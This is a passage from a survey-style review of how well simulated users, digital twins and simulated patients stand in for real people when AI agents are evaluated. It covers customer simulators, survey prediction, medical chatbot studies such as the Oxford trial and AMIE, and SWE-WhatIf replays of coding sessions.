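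The component scores published with Osim-8B combine to a five-part score of 76.4, four points lower than its score in Phan and colleagues' test. Most of the difference comes from two components. In Phan and colleagues' test, its communication style score was higher (62.1, up from 46.4) and its calibration error was lower (0.135, down from 0.255). A four-point lead is therefore weak evidence of progress, because the same simulator's score can differ by that much between laboratories.

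Phan and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.069 for their larger model, slightly below the 0.081 between groups of people. But they describe their agent as GPT-5.5, and the human success rate they compare it with, 63.6%, came from people using the GPT-5.2 agent. If the agents did differ, the low error means that a newer agent does about as well with the new simulator as an older one did with people. A stronger agent should do better than that with real customers, so the simulator could be too difficult and still appear well calibrated. To find out, researchers would need to have people do the tasks with the GPT-5.5 agent.

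## Agents that question people: simulated and real respondents

An agent's job may require it to ask a colleague for a figure, a householder which cup to fetch, or a member of the public for an opinion. In three small tests, agents that asked for facts did about as well with real people as with simulated ones, or better. People's opinions and choices have proved much harder to simulate.

### Asking people for facts they hold

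*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces a set of tasks in fictitious organisations of 2 to 20 employees, each of whom holds one document. One employee asks the agent a question, and the answer is often in other employees' documents. The agent searches a staff directory, which can be vague or wrong, decides whom to message, and combines the replies. In 22% of the tasks, the person the directory suggests doesn't have the information and must refer the agent to someone who does. GPT-4 Turbo plays the employees. A language model scores the agent's answer as 100 if it is complete, 50 if it is partly right and 0 if it is wrong.

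For 100 randomly chosen tasks, a person took over the role of one employee the agent needed to contact. Five people did 20 tasks each, with the same documents, instructions and examples as the simulator. The agent's average score was 50 with them and 44 in the full simulation. Finishing a task took 10.0 messages with people and 9.3 in the full simulation, partly because people asked more clarifying questions.

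Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, trained an agent to control a household robot that fetches and moves objects. Some of its instructions are deliberately vague, such as a request to move "a book" when there are several. The agent can then ask the user which one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash normally plays the user. On 50 such tasks, the agent succeeded 29 times with the simulated user and 27 times with a real one. The real user's answers averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user's. The few extra failures with the real user came mainly from short answers that didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby.

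In the third test, the agents did better with people than with simulated users. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained two small agents on simulated users and then tested them with people in two guessing games. In one game, the agent has to work out what the user is thinking of. The smaller agent succeeded in 25 of 41 rounds with GPT-4o as the user and 32 with people, and the larger agent in 23 and 32. In the other game, the agent has to find the hidden explanation of a strange story. The smaller agent's score rose from 0.18 out of 1 with the simulated user to 0.30 with people.

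GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", and in the story game its instructions allowed nothing else. People treated the games as a joint effort and gave hints, for instance that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". This made the game easier for the agents, so their higher scores with people are weak evidence that they had learned something useful for real conversations. Simulated customers, by contrast, were more forthcoming than people. Whether a simulator reveals too little or too much seems to depend a good deal on what its instructions allow.

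The first two tests may have come out so close because the answer was a fact the respondent already had, and the person and the model read it from the same document or looked at the same objects. A four-word answer can convey such a fact as well as a thirty-word one. A customer's role is harder, because they must keep several wishes in mind and notice when the agent gets one wrong.

The respondents also had little chance to behave like busy colleagues. Jhamtani and colleagues told their respondents to be respectful, and they note that their simulation leaves out slow replies, unreliable answers and office relationships, among other things. Mi and colleagues add that real users may change their goal halfway through a task.

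These samples are too small to rule out a moderate gap between results with simulated and real respondents, though they do rule out a collapse. If the runs are treated as independent, the robot agent's true success rate with real users could be from 23 points lower to 15 points higher than with simulated ones (at 95% confidence). For the colleague-questioning agent, the range is roughly 8 points lower to 20 points higher. Each comparison used the same tasks for simulated and real respondents, which probably narrows these ranges somewhat. The small number of real respondents is a bigger worry. Five American graduates answered for all the colleagues, and Mi et al. mention only "a real human user", so all of the robot's answers may have come from one person.

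### Predicting one person's answers

When an agent asks for an opinion, the simulator usually has no document containing the answer, so it has to predict one. A developer may want to know the average answer in a group, the effect of changing a message, or what one particular person will say. A simulator can be good at predicting one of these and bad at another. For example, if two people answer 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale and their simulations answer 6 and 2, the simulated average is correct even though each individual prediction is off by four points.

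*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most thorough attempts to simulate individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of them about their life and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the tests, which showed how consistent their answers were.

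In the revised version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received one participant's material and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld those answers and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Method of prediction | Answers matching the participant's |
|---|---|
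| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best-known figure from the earlier version of this work is 85%, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The new result on that scale is 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%. Measuring improvement from that baseline is more informative. The simulation covers about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points), while demographic details alone cover about a twentieth.

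Some of this success comes from looking up facts in the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten, and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For such questions, the simulator is in much the same position as the simulated colleague with a document.

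In the economic games, by contrast, the simulation predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. In one of these games, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation given both two-hour interviews and survey answers was off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their own choices differed by 0.21.

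Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular real person, and theirs used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared 1,784 participants with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as

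accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only the person's demographic details scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Almost all of the twins' accuracy came from general patterns the model had learned about how people answer.

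The researchers also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic details alone. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that a twin correctly predicts whether the person's answer is above or below the median about 56% of the time. The figure is about 55% for demographic details and 50% for a coin toss.

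The results of these two studies may differ because the simulations were tested on different subjects. The General Social Survey covers religion, family, work and politics, which people talk about in a long interview about their lives. Peng and colleagues used new material on narrower subjects, for which the participants' earlier answers gave fewer clues. The age of the model is a less convincing explanation, since Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was still only 0.23.

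Park and colleagues repeated one of the tests on their own data. Simulations given only demographic details matched a generic simulation more often (75%) than the person they represented (61%). Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the person more often (73%) than the generic simulation (64%). So a simulation can capture an individual if the developer has material close to the question, but low error is not enough to show that it has. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models achieved low average error by giving answers close to those of people in general.

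### Predicting a group's average

Group averages are easier to predict than individual answers because errors about individuals can cancel out, but the errors that remain are all in the same direction. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations, or about half a point on a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.5.

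This error can be converted into an equivalent number of real respondents. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Setting this equal to (0.352σ)² gives n ≈ 8, which Peng and colleagues round to 10. Even 8 is too high, because some outcomes were much further off than others and squaring gives those more weight. A developer could learn as much about the average from a handful of real respondents as from the whole panel of twins. More real respondents would reduce the error further, but more twins would not, because their bias would remain.

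Richer material helps here too. In Park and colleagues' study, using interviews and surveys cut the error in the average from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations, which by the same calculation is equivalent to surveying at most 39 people. When the population is well studied and the questions are of a familiar kind, simulations can be only slightly more accurate than simple methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions from surveys it had already seen, about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones, compared with 5.6% when the national figure was used instead.

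Some of the biases would matter a good deal to a company testing its products. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers that were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they simulated, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also tended to answer correctly factual questions that people got wrong. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a company could miss the minority of customers who would cancel over a new fee.

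### Predicting the effect of a change

An agent choosing between two messages needs an estimate of how differently people will respond to them. Researchers often express this difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A bias that shifts both groups' averages equally cancels out of d, so a simulator could get every average wrong and still get the effect right.

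Simulated effects tend to be too large. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulation overestimated the effect by a median factor of 4.9 when it used interviews and surveys, and 8.2 when it used only demographic details. Developers who plan a real trial from such a simulation would recruit too few participants. The number a trial needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size, so a 4.9-fold overestimate makes the trial about 24 times too small.

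The simulation ranked the experiments by effect size in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. That would be very useful if it held generally, since an agent choosing a message needs to know the order of the effects more than their size. But with only five experiments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. In the one experiment where people showed no clear effect, the simulation based on demographic details produced a significant positive effect and the one based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. The simulations that used interviews correctly produced no significant effect.

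Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested effects on a larger scale in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, recreates 12 published experiments and scores 45 hypotheses that later human research supports. They ran 10 models with four ways of describing the participants, using 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and description.

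For each statistical test, they calculated how probable a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect were, given the human results (h) and given the simulated ones (a). The agreement score is the probability that the two conclusions match:

score = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

If the human results make a positive effect 95% probable and no effect 5% probable, while the simulated results give 20% and 80%, the score is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. The best combination in the study averaged 0.59 and the worst 0.36. A second score compares effect sizes. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are no closer than unrelated numbers would be. The best result on this score was 0.29.

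Where the human study found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of those in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Only about a quarter of the simulated results therefore had the right direction and roughly the right size.

The benchmark takes its human effect sizes from the published experiments, some of which later research has revised downward. For example, people offer a stranger more money when the stranger can reject the split and leave both with nothing. The original study put this effect at 1.58, but later estimates are around 0.4, so a simulation that produced the later figure would count as badly wrong. However, inflated human figures should make the simulated effects look too small, and Liu and colleagues found overestimates more often than underestimates. A fairer objection is that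 many of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger ones may do better.

More detailed descriptions of the participants made little difference. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on another 15. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and adding a life story as well had almost no further effect on average.

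Testing a simulator on well-known experiments can also make it look more accurate than it is. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that the model's training data included the classic result. This matters because an agent's own messages and offers will usually be new.

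### Choosing questions, messages and offers on simulated people

None of these studies let an agent choose a message by testing it on simulated people and then measured how well that message worked on real people. We have to infer the result from the errors above, and it depends on what the agent is choosing.

Simulation looks most useful for questions that ask for facts. Jhamtani et al. found that a quarter of the failures in a sample of 40 imperfect runs came from badly worded or overly specific questions, which led the colleagues being asked to conclude that they had nothing relevant. A simulated colleague is good enough to expose that fault. The developers should have it give some very short answers, since the robot's real user gave such answers and they caused most of the extra failures.

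Messages are riskier, because an agent that tries many of them will tend to pick the one the simulator overrates most. Suppose 20 messages work equally well in reality, but the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the top-scoring message will score 0.37 higher than a typical one, though it works no better. Adding more simulated people won't help if they all share the error.

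Simulated respondents may also fail to react to what the agent is varying. In one HumanStudy-Bench experiment, people preferred a guaranteed outcome when the wording stressed gains and a gamble when it stressed losses. The simulated participants often chose the guaranteed outcome under both wordings. An agent comparing the two wordings on these participants would conclude that the wording didn't matter.

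I would trust simulated reactions to offers least of all.

Personal details did not improve predictions of what people did with real money, and the simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to the one that earns the most. Peng and colleagues' digital twins also failed to show two well-known shopping habits in which adding a third product can change people's choice between the first two. An agent that set prices or arranged options based on such simulations would be preparing for customers who calculate more carefully than real ones.

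Tailoring a message to one person requires accurate predictions about that person. Whether a digital twin is worth building for this depends on how closely its data relates to the decision. On new topics, raising accuracy from 55% to 56% would rarely justify collecting 500 answers from each customer.

It makes sense to use simulated respondents to weed out confusing questions and shortlist messages, then have real people choose from the shortlist. The size of any effect should also be measured with real people. It is still unclear how far simulation can reduce the number of real people needed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing tests of digital twins mainly measure how well they predict answers withheld from them, which doesn't establish how many real interviews a developer could skip.

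## Medical chatbots tested on simulated patients, actors and the public

Patients may not know which facts about their condition a medical chatbot needs. Someone who reports a bad headache may not think to mention that it came on suddenly, although that can completely change the advice. A study led by the University of Oxford tested how well chatbots handle this problem by giving the same cases to chatbots alone, to members of the public using the chatbots, and to simulated users. Google trained a medical chatbot called AMIE partly on simulated consultations and later tested versions of it with actors and with patients at a clinic.

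### Chatbots alone and with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a cold. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios included irrelevant details so that readers had to work out what mattered.

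The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers.

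The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots did much worse than the models alone. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the best course of action. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, but still did so in fewer than half of its answers. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

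### Where the exchange broke down

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but 69% in conversation. Much of this drop probably occurred because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

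Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as a sign of how inconsistent the models are, but a doctor would have asked the second person whether the headache came on suddenly.

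The drop from 69% to under 34.5% happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant said the AI "seemed pretty confident". A chatbot that asked better questions would reduce the first loss, but it would also have to explain its suggestions better to reduce this second one.

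The models' scores when tested alone also poorly predicted which would do best in conversation. Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions by itself, but mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to people. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that Command R+ was better in conversation, but it gives a developer no reason to choose Llama 3 for the 99.2% it scored alone.

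### The same experiment with simulated participants

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It read a scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. They ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

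The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of runs and chose the best course of action in 57.3%. The models alone had scored 95% on conditions, and the simulation reproduced more than half of the fall from that figure seen with real users. On the course of action, the models alone had averaged 56.3%, so the simulation showed no fall. A developer who relied on it would have had some warning that users might misjudge what was wrong with them, but no warning that they would choose the wrong kind of care.

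The simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line relating people's scores on the ten scenarios to the simulated scores. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored ten points higher, on average, when the simulated score was ten points higher. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

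The slopes for the course of action make the simulation look slightly worse than it was. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated participants made the right choice either every time or never, whereas people's results varied. If people scored 60% on every scenario that the simulated participants always got right, and 30% on every scenario they always got wrong, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had perfectly separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones. This doesn't explain the slopes for conditions, which were zero or slightly negative. But with only ten scenarios per chatbot, the estimates are imprecise, and the one for Command R+ is compatible with a slope of up to 0.5.

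A likely reason for the poor match is that instructions can't remove GPT-4o's medical knowledge. Even when it writes like a layperson, GPT-4o can identify which symptoms are worth mentioning and which of the chatbot's suggestions fits them. Simulated customers have a related fault, often revealing information too early. Bean and colleagues tested only one simulated patient with one set of instructions, so a better simulation might come closer to people's results.

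The human participants were not ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain. But they had a clear written description of their symptoms, whereas a sick person has to describe their own. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

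### How AMIE practised on simulated patients

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, was designed to interview patients. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe how Google trained it, starting from an older language model called PaLM 2. They had about 89,000 transcripts of real medical visits to train on. But these covered too few conditions, and they were full of slang, sarcasm, interruptions and vague references. The researchers therefore added simulated consultations, in which AMIE played every part. This is a form of self-play, and each round had five steps:

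1. For a given condition, a search engine retrieved 60 passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment. PaLM 2 removed irrelevant passages, and AMIE used the rest to write a patient's history, including the correct diagnosis.
2. AMIE played the patient, the doctor and a moderator. The patient had the history, while the doctor knew nothing about the patient in advance. The moderator decided when the consultation was over.
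3. AMIE also played a critic that knew the diagnosis and gave the doctor feedback on its manner and questions. The doctor then interviewed the same patient again from the beginning, with the earlier conversation available to it. This happened twice.
4. The researchers' software discarded consultations in which the doctor had failed to reach an accurate diagnosis.
5. The researchers fine-tuned AMIE on the remaining consultations, together with real transcripts, exam questions and other medical texts. The new version then played all the parts in the next round.

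Each round began with 11,686 consultations about 5,230 conditions, with four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the exact instructions. The patient had to answer the doctor's questions honestly and ask any of its own, and the doctor could ask no more than two questions at a time. The instructions did not tell the patient to forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or hold back something embarrassing.

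The fourth step may have made the practice easier still, because the software discarded any consultation in which a patient's confusing answers led the doctor to the wrong diagnosis. AMIE therefore learned mainly from patients it had diagnosed correctly. The simulated consultations were also short, averaging about 21 turns, compared with about 150 in the recorded visits, though those took place in person. In a separate test on simulated patients with different personalities, AMIE performed well with many but was less accurate with those who had low English literacy.

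### AMIE with patient actors

Medical schools often examine students by having them interview actors trained to play patients. Tu and colleagues adapted this exam to compare AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the United Kingdom. In each scenario, an actor had one text conversation with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE and the doctors then listed possible diagnoses and proposed next steps. Specialist doctors judged the results without being told who had produced them.

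AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26. To find out why, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. An automated scorer found these about as accurate as the diagnoses AMIE made from its own conversations. AMIE's advantage therefore came from interpreting the answers, and it was no better than the doctors at obtaining them.

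Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their actors may have described symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients would. The actors in the earlier version of the study were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who would know which symptoms a doctor wants to hear about. The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they were not used to interviewing patients by text. Because nearly all the scenarios involved a disease, the test provides little evidence about ruling disease out, which is most of the work of assessing patients in primary care.

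An actor can still reveal things a simulated patient can't, such as whether a person finds the chatbot polite or feels listened to. But the actor's symptoms, like the simulated patient's, come from a script. The study also didn't measure whether the simulated practice had helped AMIE, because the actors didn't talk to a version trained without it.

Google has also used this kind of exam to test later versions of AMIE. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE was at least as good as 21 primary care doctors at managing illness in 100 scenarios that each covered several visits.

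### AMIE with clinic patients

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston completed a conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them went on to the appointment (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE interviewed them by text and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript before the appointment. Another doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or if AMIE might cause harm.

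The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Brodeur and colleagues mention three occasions when a supervisor added or corrected something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a figure of up to six. The study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The clinic had also already screened out emergencies, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise that a real patient needed an ambulance.

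Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%. Independent doctors judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans to be about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors, but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic's doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient and read the medical records as well as AMIE's transcript.

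That transcript may also have made AMIE look more accurate. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it could rest on the judgement of a doctor who had already seen AMIE's suggestions. In 57% of their survey responses, doctors who had read these suggestions said the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. But AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, so this influence is unlikely to explain most of the result.

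Some problems arose in the clinic that a script would be unlikely to contain. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for the appointment, in one case a pregnancy-related matter and in the other mental health. AMIE also told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future. Older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines.

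Real patients also trusted AMIE less than the actors had. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of tests with actors. An actor has no private information at stake, and the actors in the earlier study didn't know whether they were talking to a doctor or a machine.

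These results can't show that AMIE's practice on simulated patients carried over to real ones, because the clinic used a different model. In the earlier study, AMIE was a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned on simulated consultations. In the clinic, it ran on Gemini 2.5 with no medical fine-tuning. The researchers had adjusted its instructions with the help of both simulated patients and extensive feedback from clinicians, but they didn't measure the effect of either.

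### Comparing the two programmes

The Oxford study's 34.5% and AMIE's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The table also includes a later Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which tested a chatbot of the same name on 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app.

| Test | Who described the symptoms | Who led the conversation | What counted as correct | Result |
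|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, final answers | People with a written scenario | The user | The person names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% |
| Oxford, conversations | People with a written scenario | The user | The chatbot mentions a relevant condition | 66% to 73% |
| Oxford, simulated | GPT-4o with a written scenario | The simulated user | The simulated user names a relevant condition | 60.7% |
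| AMIE in the clinic | Patients with their own complaint | The chatbot | The final diagnosis is among the first three suggestions | 75% |
| SymptomAI, guided interviews | App users with their own symptoms | The chatbot | The diagnosis the user reported is among five suggestions | 72% to 78% |

The results are much closer when judged by the chatbots' suggestions. The Oxford chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and AMIE's first three suggestions included the final diagnosis in 75% of cases. AMIE's real advantage may be larger, because the Oxford answer key accepted any of several conditions. The cases also differed, so the comparison is only rough.

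Part of AMIE's advantage may come from leading the conversation. SymptomAI provides better evidence on this, because Breda and colleagues randomly assigned app users to five versions of the chatbot. One let users lead. The other four asked for more information before giving a final diagnosis, and their accuracy was on average 27.6% higher. The researchers had to rely on users to report what a clinician had diagnosed, and only 1,228 did. Even so, people describing their own symptoms gave the chatbot more useful information when it interviewed them.

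Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford study largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information. That explains only part of the problem, because the larger drop in performance came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The accuracy figures for SymptomAI and AMIE don't measure whether patients understood the suggestions well enough to act on them. AMIE's patients already had an appointment with a doctor who would check AMIE's suggestions, so they didn't have to choose where to seek care, as the Oxford participants did. AMIE's results therefore support using a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment, but they don't contradict the Oxford finding that chatbots failed to help people decide for themselves what to do.

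The two groups seem to disagree about whether results from simulated consultations carry over to real ones. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that they do, because doctors rated AMIE's conversations even more highly in the clinic than in the earlier study with actors. But the model had changed between the studies, and a better model could have earned higher ratings even if actors were a poor guide to real patients. The Oxford study is a stronger test because it used the same chatbots and scenarios for both simulated and human participants. However, it compared human participants with a simulated patient rather than with actors, so it doesn't show that actors are a poor guide.

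If actors had also taken part in the Oxford experiment, using the same chatbots and scenarios, the researchers could have measured how much more closely actors resemble the public than simulated patients do. Simulated patients could also help find faults before any person takes part. For example, a developer could instruct a simulated patient to report a headache but mention that it came on suddenly only if asked, then count how often the chatbot asks.

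Google is now working with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, on a nationwide randomised study of AI in real online care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. To show how well simulation predicts the study's results, Google would also need to test the same version of the AI on simulated patients and publish those results.

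## Simulating the users of coding and writing agents from recorded sessions

People who use AI agents to write programs or documents leave detailed records of their work. A recorded coding session contains the messages the user typed, the agent's replies, and the results of the commands it ran. Researchers can use such a record to simulate a real person with a real task, instead of an invented customer like those in τ-bench. As with any recording, however, the person was replying only to the original agent.

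### From a record to a simulated user

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) starts with a recorded session and a copy of the project as it stood when the session began. A new agent receives the copy and the user's opening request, and a simulated version of the user responds to whatever the agent does.

In one recorded session, the user wanted a typed command to print its help text when given an argument without one of its options. The original agent began editing the code straight away. The user stopped it and asked for a new branch first, a separate line of work that leaves the main version untouched. Once the agent had made the change, the user ran a command to start a review. The change passed, and the review included a suggestion to add a short hint explaining why the help text appeared. The user asked for the hint, provided it was a small change.

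The user's messages from a recorded session may make little sense when sent to another agent. For example, if the new agent's review never suggests a hint, the user has no reason to ask for one.

Kim and colleagues therefore use language models to turn the session into a list of what the user wanted. Each entry includes the criteria for accepting the work and any conditions that led the user to ask for it. The list for this session has four entries: the help text, the branch, the review (once the help text works) and the hint (only if a review suggests it). A criterion can require a particular method only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it, so the new agent is otherwise free to solve the problem differently. A simple program also builds a style profile from the user's messages, with features such as length, punctuation and whether they include "please".

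After each of the new agent's turns, a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met. The software updates the list, and the model then chooses what to ask for next and writes the message in the user's style.

In one replay of this session, the new agent's change also printed the help text when an option was present, so the simulated user asked the agent to correct this. The agent then couldn't run the review command, a problem that hadn't occurred in the original session, so the simulated user asked it to review the changes itself. That review suggested no hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the review suggested a hint, and the simulated user requested it.

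These replies are sensible, but the record can't show whether the real person would have given them. When the review command failed, that person might have reviewed the code by hand or given up. Kim and colleagues therefore make the simulated user ignore anything the record contains no evidence about. If a new agent fills the code with unnecessary comments and the real user never mentioned comments, the simulated user won't object. It also accepts anything the real user didn't object to. This could favour agents whose faults differ from the original agent's, because the record contains no complaints about those faults.

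Developers can avoid simulating the user by keeping the recorded conversation and regenerating only the model's next reply, but this doesn't show how the rest of the session would have gone.

### Copying the user and reacting to a new agent

Kim and colleagues compared SWE-WhatIf with three other simulators on 89 recorded sessions. One, from the earlier project SWE-Together, has a script of the real user's later messages and the conditions for sending each. Another, SWE-Interact, plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. The third has only the list of goals and criteria. All four ran on the same language model.

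The first test measured how well each simulator could reproduce the real user's replies. Each simulator received the recorded conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next message. Another model rated how closely this matched the real message in content and style, from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2, SWE-Together 51.3, SWE-Interact 35.0 and the simulator given only the goals 26.3. The top score corresponds to an average rating of 3.1 out of 5, so even when continuing the real conversation, the best simulator resembled the user only moderately well. When the simulators wrote three messages in a row, SWE-WhatIf's score fell to 44.9, or 2.8 out of 5.

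Testing how a simulated user reacts to a new agent is harder, because there is no real reply to compare with. But the recorded session does show which of the original agent's actions the user disliked. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two agents, one instructed to repeat those actions and the other to avoid them. For instance, if the user had complained that the agent saved every change to the project's history without asking, the first agent would always do this and the second would ask first. A good simulated user should make fewer corrections when working with the second agent.

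The score for each replay takes account of both the agent's success and the user's effort:

score = percentage of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

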